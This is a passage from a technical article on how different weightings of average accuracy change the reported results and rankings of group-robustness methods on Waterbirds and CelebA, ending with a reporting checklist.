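Liu and colleagues compared five methods on Waterbirds. One of them, CVaR DRO, minimizes the average loss over the hardest fraction of the training images. The table gives the average they published for each method, the raw test average that follows from their figures, and the raw test average for the same method in SubpopBench. Only standard training has published group accuracies, so the other entries in the middle column are minimums, calculated the same way as JTT's in the section on robust methods.

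| Method | Training-weighted average | Raw test average, same networks | Raw test average, SubpopBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.3% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| CVaR DRO | 96.0% | At least 86.5% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | At least 92.5% | 88.8% |
| JTT | 93.3% | At least 90.1% | 88.8% |
| LfF | 91.2% | At least 84.9% | 87.0% |

Standard training has the highest training-weighted average, but at least three of the other four methods beat it on the raw test average. This assumes the paper used training weights for all five methods. In SubpopBench, standard training comes last. The other four methods keep the same order in the first and last columns, except that group DRO and JTT tie in SubpopBench. In this comparison, the choice of average mostly affects whether the robust methods beat the baseline, and has little effect on how they rank against each other.

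### Data pruning on Waterbirds

The average matters more for a method that changes the training set itself, such as DRoP, the data-pruning method of Vysogorets and colleagues. DRoP first trains a network briefly on the full set and measures its accuracy *r*<sub>g</sub> on held-out images from each group. To keep a share *d* of the whole training set, it then keeps this share of group *g*:

$$d_g = d\,\frac{1-r_g}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_g \frac{m_g}{m}\,(1-r_g)$$

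The share is proportional to the group's error rate, and *Z* scales the shares to give the required total. If the formula gives more images than a group has, DRoP keeps the whole group and divides the surplus among the others. Within a group, it chooses images at random.

Vysogorets and colleagues compared DRoP on Waterbirds with other pruning methods, including plain random pruning and EL2N, which keeps the images that are hardest for a briefly trained network to classify. They started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for 300 epochs (passes through the training data), with three random seeds. They used half of the test set to measure the accuracies that DRoP requires, and tested the final networks on the other half. That half has about 321 images of waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 70% on this group has a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 1.8 on the full test set.

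DRoP clearly improved worst-group accuracy, to about the level of JTT and similar methods that train on all the data, but its training-weighted average fell sharply once it kept 40% or less of the training set. When Vysogorets and colleagues plotted the raw test average instead, DRoP remained strong relative to the other pruning methods. They report this second comparison only as curves, with no table of values.

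The difference comes from the group sizes. The next table shows how many images random pruning and DRoP would keep when pruning the training set to 10% of its size. The DRoP column uses the error rates of Liu and colleagues' standard network, so the counts in the actual experiment would have differed somewhat.

| Group | Full training set | Random pruning to 10% | DRoP to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 350 | 92 |
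| Landbirds on water | 184 | 18 | 184 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 6 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 106 | 147 |

DRoP would keep every image from the minority groups and fewer than 3% of the landbirds on land. Half of its training images would then come from the minority groups, as in the test set. Even at 40%, where the fall begins, it would keep only about 646 landbirds on land, compared with about 1,400 under random pruning.

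Losing a point of accuracy on landbirds on land lowers the training-weighted average nearly twice as much as it lowers the raw test average. Gains on the minority groups, which DRoP protects, can make up for that loss only in the raw test average, where those groups have half of the total weight.

Vysogorets and colleagues object that training weights put DRoP at a disadvantage. Their objection is fair if the aim is to do well on all four groups, but the fall in average accuracy isn't an artefact of the weights. The minority groups have too little weight to cause such a sharp fall, so the pruned networks must have become less accurate on birds in their usual surroundings.

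### The leaders in SubpopBench

The table lists the method with the highest score on each average in Yang and colleagues' SubpopBench results, for the setting where group labels are available. It also gives the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Dataset | Average | Leader | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Raw test | MMD, 93.0 ± 0.1 | LISA, 92.8 ± 0.2 |
| Waterbirds | Group-balanced | DFR, 92.1 ± 0.1 | LISA, 92.0 ± 0.1 |
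| CelebA | Raw test | Mixup, 95.4 ± 0.1 | CVaR DRO, 95.2 ± 0.1 |
| CelebA | Class-balanced | LISA, 94.0 ± 0.1 | Balanced softmax, 93.9 ± 0.1 |
| CelebA | Group-balanced | Group DRO, 92.6 ± 0.1; ReWeight, 92.6 ± 0.2; CBLoss, 92.6 ± 0.2 | DFR, 92.3 ± 0.0 |

Mixup trains on blends of randomly chosen images, while LISA trains on blends chosen to weaken the link between the label and the misleading attribute. ReWeight and CBLoss give more weight to images from small groups. Balanced softmax corrects the network's output probabilities for unequal class sizes.

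Most of these leads are too small to mean much. MMD and LISA are within their deviations of each other on Waterbirds, as are DFR and LISA on Waterbirds and LISA and balanced softmax on CelebA. Mixup's leads of 0.2 points over CVaR DRO and 0.3 points over standard training are each no larger than the two methods' deviations added together.

The three tied methods on CelebA are 0.3 points ahead of DFR, which is more than the deviations, but those cover only differences between training runs. Each additional blond man DFR classified correctly, out of 180, would add 0.14 points to its average, so two would almost close the gap.

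The changes further down are much larger. Mixup ranks first of 19 methods on CelebA's raw test average but fifteenth on the group-balanced average, while Group DRO rises from sixteenth to a tie for first. Picking the top method by raw average gives a worst-group accuracy of 57.8%, whereas picking any of the three leaders by group-balanced average gives at least 89.0%.

MMD and DFR also swap order on Waterbirds, with gaps larger than their deviations. MMD is 0.7 points ahead on the raw test average but 1.6 points behind on the group-balanced average. Solving for the class accuracies, as before, gives MMD 95.0% on landbirds and 86.0% on waterbirds, compared with 92.5% and 91.7% for DFR. MMD therefore gets about 113 more landbirds right and 73 more waterbirds wrong. This net gain of 40 images puts it ahead on the raw average only because the test set contains so many landbirds.

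Yang and colleagues tuned all these methods with their oracle criterion rather than for an average accuracy, so different tuning could change which methods come out ahead.

### Two CelebA methods with the same average

MMD and ReWeightCRT tie on raw test average on CelebA, with both classifying 92.5% of images correctly. But worst-group accuracy is 24.4% for MMD and 87.2% for ReWeightCRT, which trains a network normally and then retrains its last layer with extra weight on rare images.

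The class accuracies show how this can happen:

| | MMD | ReWeightCRT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on dark-haired people | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy on blonds | 49.5% | 94.6% |
| Dark-haired people misclassified | About 154 | About 1,355 |
| Blonds misclassified | About 1,343 | About 143 |
| Class-balanced average | 74.3% | 93.4% |
| Group-balanced average | 68.5% | 91.8% |

MMD and ReWeightCRT each make about 1,500 mistakes on the 19,962 test images, but nearly all of MMD's are on blond people and nearly all of ReWeightCRT's are on dark-haired people. The raw test average counts every mistake equally. The class-balanced average counts a mistake on a blond person 6.5 times as heavily, because the test set has 6.5 times as many dark-haired people. ReWeightCRT is therefore 19 points ahead on the class-balanced average.

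MMD is still better for some purposes, because when it labels someone blond, it is right 90.1% of the time, compared with 65.1% for ReWeightCRT. Switching to training weights would not separate the two methods either, because CelebA's training and test sets have such similar group proportions.

### The gap between average and worst-group accuracy

Subtracting worst-group accuracy from average accuracy gives a single number for how unevenly a classifier performs. This gap depends on the same weights as the average:

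$$A - a_{\text{worst}} = \sum_g w_g\,(a_g - a_{\text{worst}})$$

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is the weighted mean of the differences between each group's accuracy and the worst group's. For Liu and colleagues' standard network on Waterbirds, the gap is 24.7 points with the training-weighted average and 13.3 points with the raw test average. Both figures come from the same four group accuracies, so gaps from papers that use different averages cannot be compared.

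The choice also affects how much a method appears to help. With training weights, JTT's gap is 6.6 points, which is 18.1 points smaller than standard training's. With the raw test average, JTT's gap is at least 3.4 points, so the reduction is at most 9.9 points, a little over half as large.

On CelebA, the choice can reverse a ranking by gap. These are the SubpopBench figures for standard training and LfF:

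| | Standard training | LfF |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 62.6% | 53.0% |
| Raw test average | 95.1% | 81.1% |
| Gap, raw test average | 32.5 points | 28.1 points |
| Gap, class-balanced average | 30.8 points | 32.3 points |
| Gap, group-balanced average | 24.3 points | 25.3 points |

LfF has the smaller gap with the raw test average and the larger gap with the other two. The differences are small next to LfF's deviations, which are 5.6 points for the raw average and 4.3 for worst-group accuracy, so the reversal mainly illustrates the arithmetic. Any such gap can also be smaller for a less accurate method. LfF is less accurate on the worst group and on every average, and its raw gap is smaller only because its raw average dropped further than its worst-group accuracy did.

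The difference between the highest and lowest accuracy uses no weights, so it avoids the first problem. Vysogorets and colleagues use that measure for classes. A method can still improve on it just by getting worse on its best class.

### Choosing a checkpoint by validation average

A researcher usually trains many networks, or saves many checkpoints of one, and keeps whichever does best on the validation set. The Waterbirds validation set, like the test set, splits each bird type evenly between backgrounds, so which checkpoint has the highest average can depend on the weighting. If the two invented Waterbirds models from earlier were checkpoints of one network, a researcher using training weights would keep the first, with a worst-group accuracy of 70%, and one using raw accuracy would keep the second, with 91%.

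With training weights, the rule barely responds to accuracy on waterbirds on land. If accuracy on that group fell from 90% to 70%, the training-weighted validation average would fall by 0.23 points, compared with 2.2 points for the raw average. For a model like the first invented one, the standard error of the training-weighted average on the 1,199 validation images is about 0.54 points. Some of this error cancels when the checkpoints are compared on the same images, but small changes on the majority groups could easily hide the 0.23-point drop.

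Yang and colleagues tracked each network's validation results during training and used different selection rules to decide when to stop. For each rule, they compared the resulting worst-group test accuracy with the best at any stopping point. None of the rules below needs group labels. The entries show how many points of worst-group accuracy were lost, with the spread across networks.

| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | Waterbirds | CelebA | Mean over 12 datasets |
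|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw average | 7.2 ± 11.7 | 18.6 ± 12.0 | 10.2 |
| Highest class-balanced average | 1.3 ± 1.9 | 4.4 ± 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Highest accuracy on the worse class | 0.8 ± 1.4 | 5.0 ± 6.3 | 2.4 |

Replacing the raw average with the class-balanced average recovers 5.9 points on Waterbirds and 14.2 on CelebA. The loss from using the raw average has a mean of 7.2 and a spread of 11.7. Since a loss cannot be negative, this suggests that it was small for many networks and large for some.

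Three other datasets in the benchmark, ImageNetBG, Living17 and MultiNLI, serve as a check because their classes are equal or nearly equal in size, which makes the raw and class-balanced averages almost the same rule. Both rules lose the same number of points on each dataset, with 0.9 on ImageNetBG, 4.5 on Living17 and 3.7 on MultiNLI. This supports the view that the difference on Waterbirds and CelebA comes from how the two averages weight the classes.

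On Waterbirds, the class-balanced rule gives waterbirds on land a quarter of the weight without needing background labels. This depends on the validation set splitting each class evenly between land and water backgrounds, which a random sample of the training data would not do.

On CelebA, blond men still have only about 3% of the weight in the class-balanced average. Selecting by that average probably helps them indirectly, because a checkpoint that recognizes more blonds overall is likely to recognize more blond men too. Yang and colleagues don't test selection by the training-weighted average. On CelebA, it should lower worst-group accuracy about as much as selection by the raw average does. On Waterbirds, it would probably lower it more, since the training-weighted average gives waterbirds on land about a tenth of the weight that the raw average does.

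### Tuning for the average in JTT

Liu and colleagues tuned three methods on Waterbirds and CelebA twice, once for average validation accuracy and once for worst-group validation accuracy. The table shows the resulting worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
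| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Tuning for the average lowers worst-group accuracy by 13.9 to 52.8 points and changes the ranking of methods. LfF beats CVaR DRO on both datasets when both are tuned for the worst group, but falls well behind it when both are tuned for the average. On Waterbirds, JTT tuned for the average does worse than standard training tuned for the worst group, which reached 72.6%. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for the average typically led to a weaker penalty on large weights and longer training, and such methods tend to lose their advantage under those conditions.

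The paper doesn't state how it weights the validation average. Its test average on Waterbirds is training-weighted, which makes training weights plausible for validation too, but the size of the losses can't confirm this. The losses on Waterbirds are larger than the 7.2-point loss from using the raw average in SubpopBench, as one would expect from training weights. But the losses are also larger than in SubpopBench on CelebA, where the two weightings are almost the same. Differences in the methods and in the settings searched could explain the larger losses on both datasets.

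### Selection within bands of average accuracy

A researcher can also require average accuracy to fall within a fixed band, instead of maximizing it, and choose the network with the best worst-group accuracy inside that band. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access*, do this to evaluate Antigone, a method for tuning networks when the validation set has no group labels. Antigone trains ordinary classifiers and uses the validation images that a classifier gets right and wrong as stand-ins for the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. It picks the classifier whose "right" and "wrong" sets have the most different average images.

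On Waterbirds, Veldanda and colleagues used five half-point bands of validation accuracy, from 94% to 96.5%. The table gives the test results in the highest and lowest bands for JTT tuned with true group labels and with Antigone's substitute labels.

| Validation band | True labels: average | True labels: worst group | Antigone: average | Antigone: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% to 96.5% | 96.3% | 83.0% | 96.3% | 83.0% |
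| 94% to 94.5% | 93.8% | 88.1% | 93.7% | 87.9% |

Accepting a test average about 2.5 points lower raises worst-group accuracy by about 5 points, and Antigone does nearly as well as the true labels. The stand-in labels are less reliable on CelebA, where the bands run from 90% to 95%. With true labels, worst-group accuracy rises from 62.1% in the highest band to 78.6% in the lowest. With Antigone, it peaks at 68.1% in the middle band and then drops to about 63%.

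Veldanda and colleagues don't say which average they use on Waterbirds, but their baseline results show that the test average must be training-weighted. Standard training has an average of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 59.1%, and with that worst-group accuracy a raw test average could not exceed 95.5%. The validation bands almost certainly use the same weights, because the test averages follow them closely.

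On Waterbirds, no networks might fall within these bands if they were applied to unweighted validation accuracy, because the lowest band starts at 94% and the highest unweighted test accuracy of any method in SubpopBench is 93.0%. On CelebA, the bands would select mostly the same networks under either weighting.

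## Which average should a paper report?

A paper on Waterbirds or CelebA should report all four group accuracies, because a reader can compute any of the averages from them. Most researchers also want one average for the main table, and each of the four candidates has a good argument for it and a serious weakness.

### Training-weighted average

The training-weighted average estimates how often a classifier would be right on new images like the ones it learned from. Sagawa and colleagues also reported this average in 2019, so later papers that use it can compare their results directly with theirs.

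It can also show a loss that other figures don't. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) compares two ways of making the four Waterbirds groups count equally in training. One gives more weight to images from small groups, and the other discards about 95% of the training images so that every group is the same size as the smallest.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Group-balanced average | Training-weighted average |
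|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 86.1% | 89.3% | 95.1% |
| Discarding images | 86.5% | 88.2% | 87.3% |

The two methods look equivalent in the first two columns, and only the last column shows how much accuracy the second method lost on birds in their usual surroundings.

The main objection is that the weights describe no real population of birds. Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% association themselves and give no field data for it. Chakraborty and colleagues defend the skew as one that may arise in real-world data. This is reasonable, since gulls do spend more time near water than in bamboo forests, but it doesn't justify 95% in particular. If the association were 80%, the first invented model from earlier would average 93.2% instead of 96.9% with the same predictions.

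Other researchers have changed the strength of the association. *Attention IoU* (2025) varies it from 50% to 100%, with 20 networks per setting, and worst-group accuracy falls from 81% to 21% across that range. *AIM* also tests a 100% version. At 100%, training weights give the minority groups no weight, so a classifier that used only the background would have a perfect average.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) shows that the problem is already visible at 95%. The paper tests a trained Waterbirds model on 1,000 test images, then on only the regions the model had retained as foreground, then on only the remaining background. It reports all four group accuracies each time, so readers can calculate the training-weighted average.

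| Input | Worst-group accuracy | Raw test average | Training-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete input | 70.5% | 84.7% | 96.5% |
| Foreground only | 78.1% | 84.1% | 88.4% |
| Background only | 30.3% | 61.3% | 89.1% |

The model's training-weighted average accuracies from the background and from the foreground differ by 0.7 points, which is well within the sampling error for 1,000 images. Its raw test averages differ by almost 23 points.

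### Raw test average

The raw test average is simple and requires no group labels. On Waterbirds it has another advantage, since the backgrounds are evenly split and so carry no information about the label. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) points out that even a model adapted to such a split would gain nothing by using the background.

However, Sagawa and colleagues chose the even split just as they chose the 95%, and they don't suggest that an even split reflects where waterbirds live.

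Reporting the raw test average next to worst-group accuracy also counts a gain in robustness twice. The second invented model from the section on robust methods scores 21 points higher than the first on worst-group accuracy and 6.4 points higher on the raw test average, but neither number shows that it loses roughly 4.3 points on the majority groups.

This second objection hardly applies to CelebA. Blond men make up less than 1% of the test images, and the raw test average does show how much average accuracy a robust method loses.

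### Class-balanced average

Researchers can compute the class-balanced average even when nobody has recorded the misleading attribute. It also stops a classifier from scoring well by ignoring a rare class. Predicting "not blond" for every CelebA image gives a raw test average of 86.7% but a class-balanced average of only 50%.

The class-balanced average can stay high even when a network fails on a small group within a class. Liu and colleagues trained a CelebA network in the ordinary way, and its average is 91.6%, although it recognizes only 47.2% of blond men as blond. If it misclassified every blond man, the average would still be 90.0%.

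### Group-balanced average

An average that weights all four groups equally suits a researcher who cares equally about each group and has no particular population in mind. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses this average, which it calls "average group accuracy", alongside worst-group accuracy.

On CelebA, a quarter of the weight then rests on 180 test images of blond men. For a network that classifies 89% of them correctly, as group DRO does in SubpopBench, this group alone contributes a standard error of

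$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{180}} = 0.58 \text{ points}$$

The other three groups raise the total standard error only to about 0.60 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.2 points. The same network's raw test average has a standard error of 0.20 points. The test set would have to contain more than 1,500 blond men to reduce their contribution to 0.20 points, and even the CelebA training set has only 1,387.

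The problem can be far worse with validation sets, some of which had only two images from each minority group in the reproducibility study. The study calls model selection by the group-balanced average "inherently unreliable" in such cases. With four groups, one more correct answer in a two-image group raises the average by 12.5 percentage points.

### What the four group accuracies add

Many papers print one average and the worst-group accuracy. Those two numbers can't determine four group accuracies, so a reader usually can't convert one average into another. The two invented Waterbirds models below would look the same in a paper that used training weights:

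| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.00% | 97.95% |
| Landbirds on water | 75.00% | 95.00% |
| Waterbirds on land | 70.00% | 70.00% |
| Waterbirds on water | 95.00% | 95.00% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Training-weighted average | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Raw test average | 86.0% | 93.4% |
| Group-balanced average | 84.8% | 89.5% |

Model B is much better on landbirds on water and slightly worse on landbirds on land, and under training weights the two differences cancel.

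A reader who has all four group accuracies can easily calculate any of the averages. Rounding each accuracy to a tenth of a point changes an average by at most 0.05 points, because the weights add up to 1.

A reader who also has the group counts can compute precision, which Yang and colleagues want papers to report alongside worst-group accuracy. Precision depends on the mix of groups too. When the model in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* labels an image "waterbird", it would be right about 61% of the time with the full test set's mix of groups and 89% with the training set's mix.

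A paper that averages over several training runs should report the mean worst-group accuracy alongside the four group accuracies, because readers can't calculate it from the group means. Suppose waterbirds on land score 70% in one run and 75% in the next, while landbirds on water score 75% and then 70%. Worst-group accuracy is 70% in both runs, but each of these groups averages 72.5%. The paper should also give the standard deviation of any average it reports, because readers can't calculate that from the groups' separate standard deviations.

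### Accuracy over a range of group proportions

Researchers can also report accuracy over many group mixes. Sun and colleagues did so for Colored MNIST and for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. On CheXpert, the models had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the patient's sex was the potentially misleading attribute. Sun and colleagues made 21 test mixes, ranging from a perfect link between label and attribute to a perfect link in the opposite direction, and trained every model on a mix close to one end of that range.

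The scores are the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Standard training did steadily worse as the test mix moved away from the training mix, while methods designed to ignore the attribute stayed about level. Sun and colleagues' own method estimates the new mix from unlabelled test images and adjusts its predictions to match. It did best towards both ends of the range of mixes, where the attribute is informative, and in the middle it only matched the methods designed to ignore the attribute.

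Sun and colleagues conclude that a "spurious" cue can be useful if the mix of groups in the test data is known, just as a doctor considers how common a disease is among similar patients. On the Waterbirds test mix, their method averaged 95.2% and standard training 93.2%. Maity and colleagues also prefer adapting to a target mix over the "more conservative goal" of maximizing worst-group accuracy. They scored Waterbirds models on five target mixes, four of which contained only two groups. Selecting a model with their estimated weights instead of ordinary validation accuracy raised minority-group accuracy from 61.6% to 74.1%, while majority-group accuracy stayed at 97.8%.

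A full curve is worth printing for methods that adapt. For a classifier with fixed predictions, it adds nothing to two numbers. Let *M* be accuracy on the majority groups, *m* accuracy on the minority groups and *p* the minority groups' share of the images. If the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds stays the same, accuracy is a straight line in *p*:

$$A(p) = (1-p)\,M + p\,m$$

Readers can then compare two classifiers by where their lines cross. The two invented models from the section on robust methods tie when the minority groups make up about 20% of the images. The ordinary model is more accurate below that share, and the robust one above it. In the published results of Liu and colleagues, standard training and JTT cross between 17% and 27%, assuming that JTT's average is training-weighted. Readers can compare the crossing point with the minority share they expect in their own images, which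 probably matches neither the training set's 5% nor the test set's 50%.

### Disagreement about reporting an average at all

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) rejects average group accuracy as "not a good metric". It argues that a model can do well on the majority groups by learning the spurious correlation, so their accuracy and any average that includes it are misleading. The paper judges methods by minority-group accuracy instead. The background-only result above supports this choice if the question is whether a model recognizes birds. But minority-group accuracy doesn't measure how much accuracy a method loses on the majority groups, and the paper also reports majority-group accuracy.

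Seo and Han take the opposite position, that robust accuracy is incomplete without average accuracy. They multiply a trained classifier's score for each class by an adjustable factor, which makes the classifier more or less likely to predict that class. Each setting of the factors gives an average accuracy and a worst-group accuracy, with no retraining. Their summary measure, "robust coverage", is the area under the curve of the best worst-group accuracy available at each minimum level of average accuracy.

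This changes some conclusions on CelebA. Before scaling, LfF and JTT have worst-group accuracies of 55.6% and 75.1%, well above the 34.5% of standard training. But their robust coverage is 74.1% and 77.3%, below the 83.0% of standard training. Much of their apparent advantage may therefore come from predicting "blond" more readily, which a simple adjustment can also achieve. Robust coverage still doesn't settle which average to use, because it is the area under a curve with average accuracy on one axis. Seo and Han use training weights for Waterbirds, and other weights would give a different area.

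Yang and colleagues call for more realistic metrics than worst-group accuracy alone, but they don't choose one average for every purpose. Two papers measure overall performance in other ways. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) pairs worst-group accuracy with accuracy on ImageNet, a large general image collection. This avoids counting the worst group twice, but it can't reveal a drop in overall accuracy on the benchmark task. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs worst-group accuracy with "cue-aligned accuracy", which on Waterbirds is accuracy on the two majority groups. This checks whether a correction lowers accuracy on images that the model already classified correctly.

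Cue-aligned accuracy is probably the best average to report alongside worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. It shows nearly the same loss as the training-weighted average but doesn't depend on the choice of 95%. Comparisons with older results still require the training-weighted average. On CelebA, the raw test average is a reasonable choice.

### A reporting checklist

1. Name the weights in the table caption, for example "weighted by training-set group shares". "Average" and "adjusted" are both ambiguous.
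2. List the four group accuracies and the number of test images in each group.
3. Use one average per table. If a second one is needed, give it its own labelled column.
4. Never copy a baseline from a paper that uses a different average. Convert it if the group accuracies are available, and otherwise rerun the method or leave the cell empty.

Test counts help readers catch mistakes. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) lists 2,880 blond women in the CelebA test set, 400 more than other papers list, and 6,993 Waterbirds test images. The Waterbirds figure is the sum of the 5,794 test images and the 1,199 validation images. The researchers may have tested on both sets or only miscounted, but a reader could not have noticed the problem without the count.

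A second, labelled average can be informative, as *Who Called?* (2026) shows in a different field. It tests methods for identifying which zebra finch in a group made a call, and reports one average that weights ten birds equally and another that weights them by their number of test recordings. The method SRP±20 scores higher than SpatialScorer on the first average (53.5% vs. 49.5%) but lower on the second (52.9% vs. 58.3%).

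Copying baselines from earlier papers saves a lot of computing, and it is harmless when the papers define average accuracy the same way. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes rerunning earlier methods only on two other datasets, where published numbers are missing, so its Waterbirds baselines presumably come from earlier papers. Luo and colleagues list JTT's original 93.3% on Waterbirds, which is almost certainly training-weighted, so the other averages in that column need the same weights to be comparable. Their table also gives JTT a CelebA average of 88.0% twice, once with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% and once with 40.6%. The second 88.0% is probably a copying error, because the 40.6% comes from a version that Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy, which should have a higher average. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via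 Influence Functions* leaves the average blank for one baseline, which is less convenient for readers but safer than a number computed with different weights.
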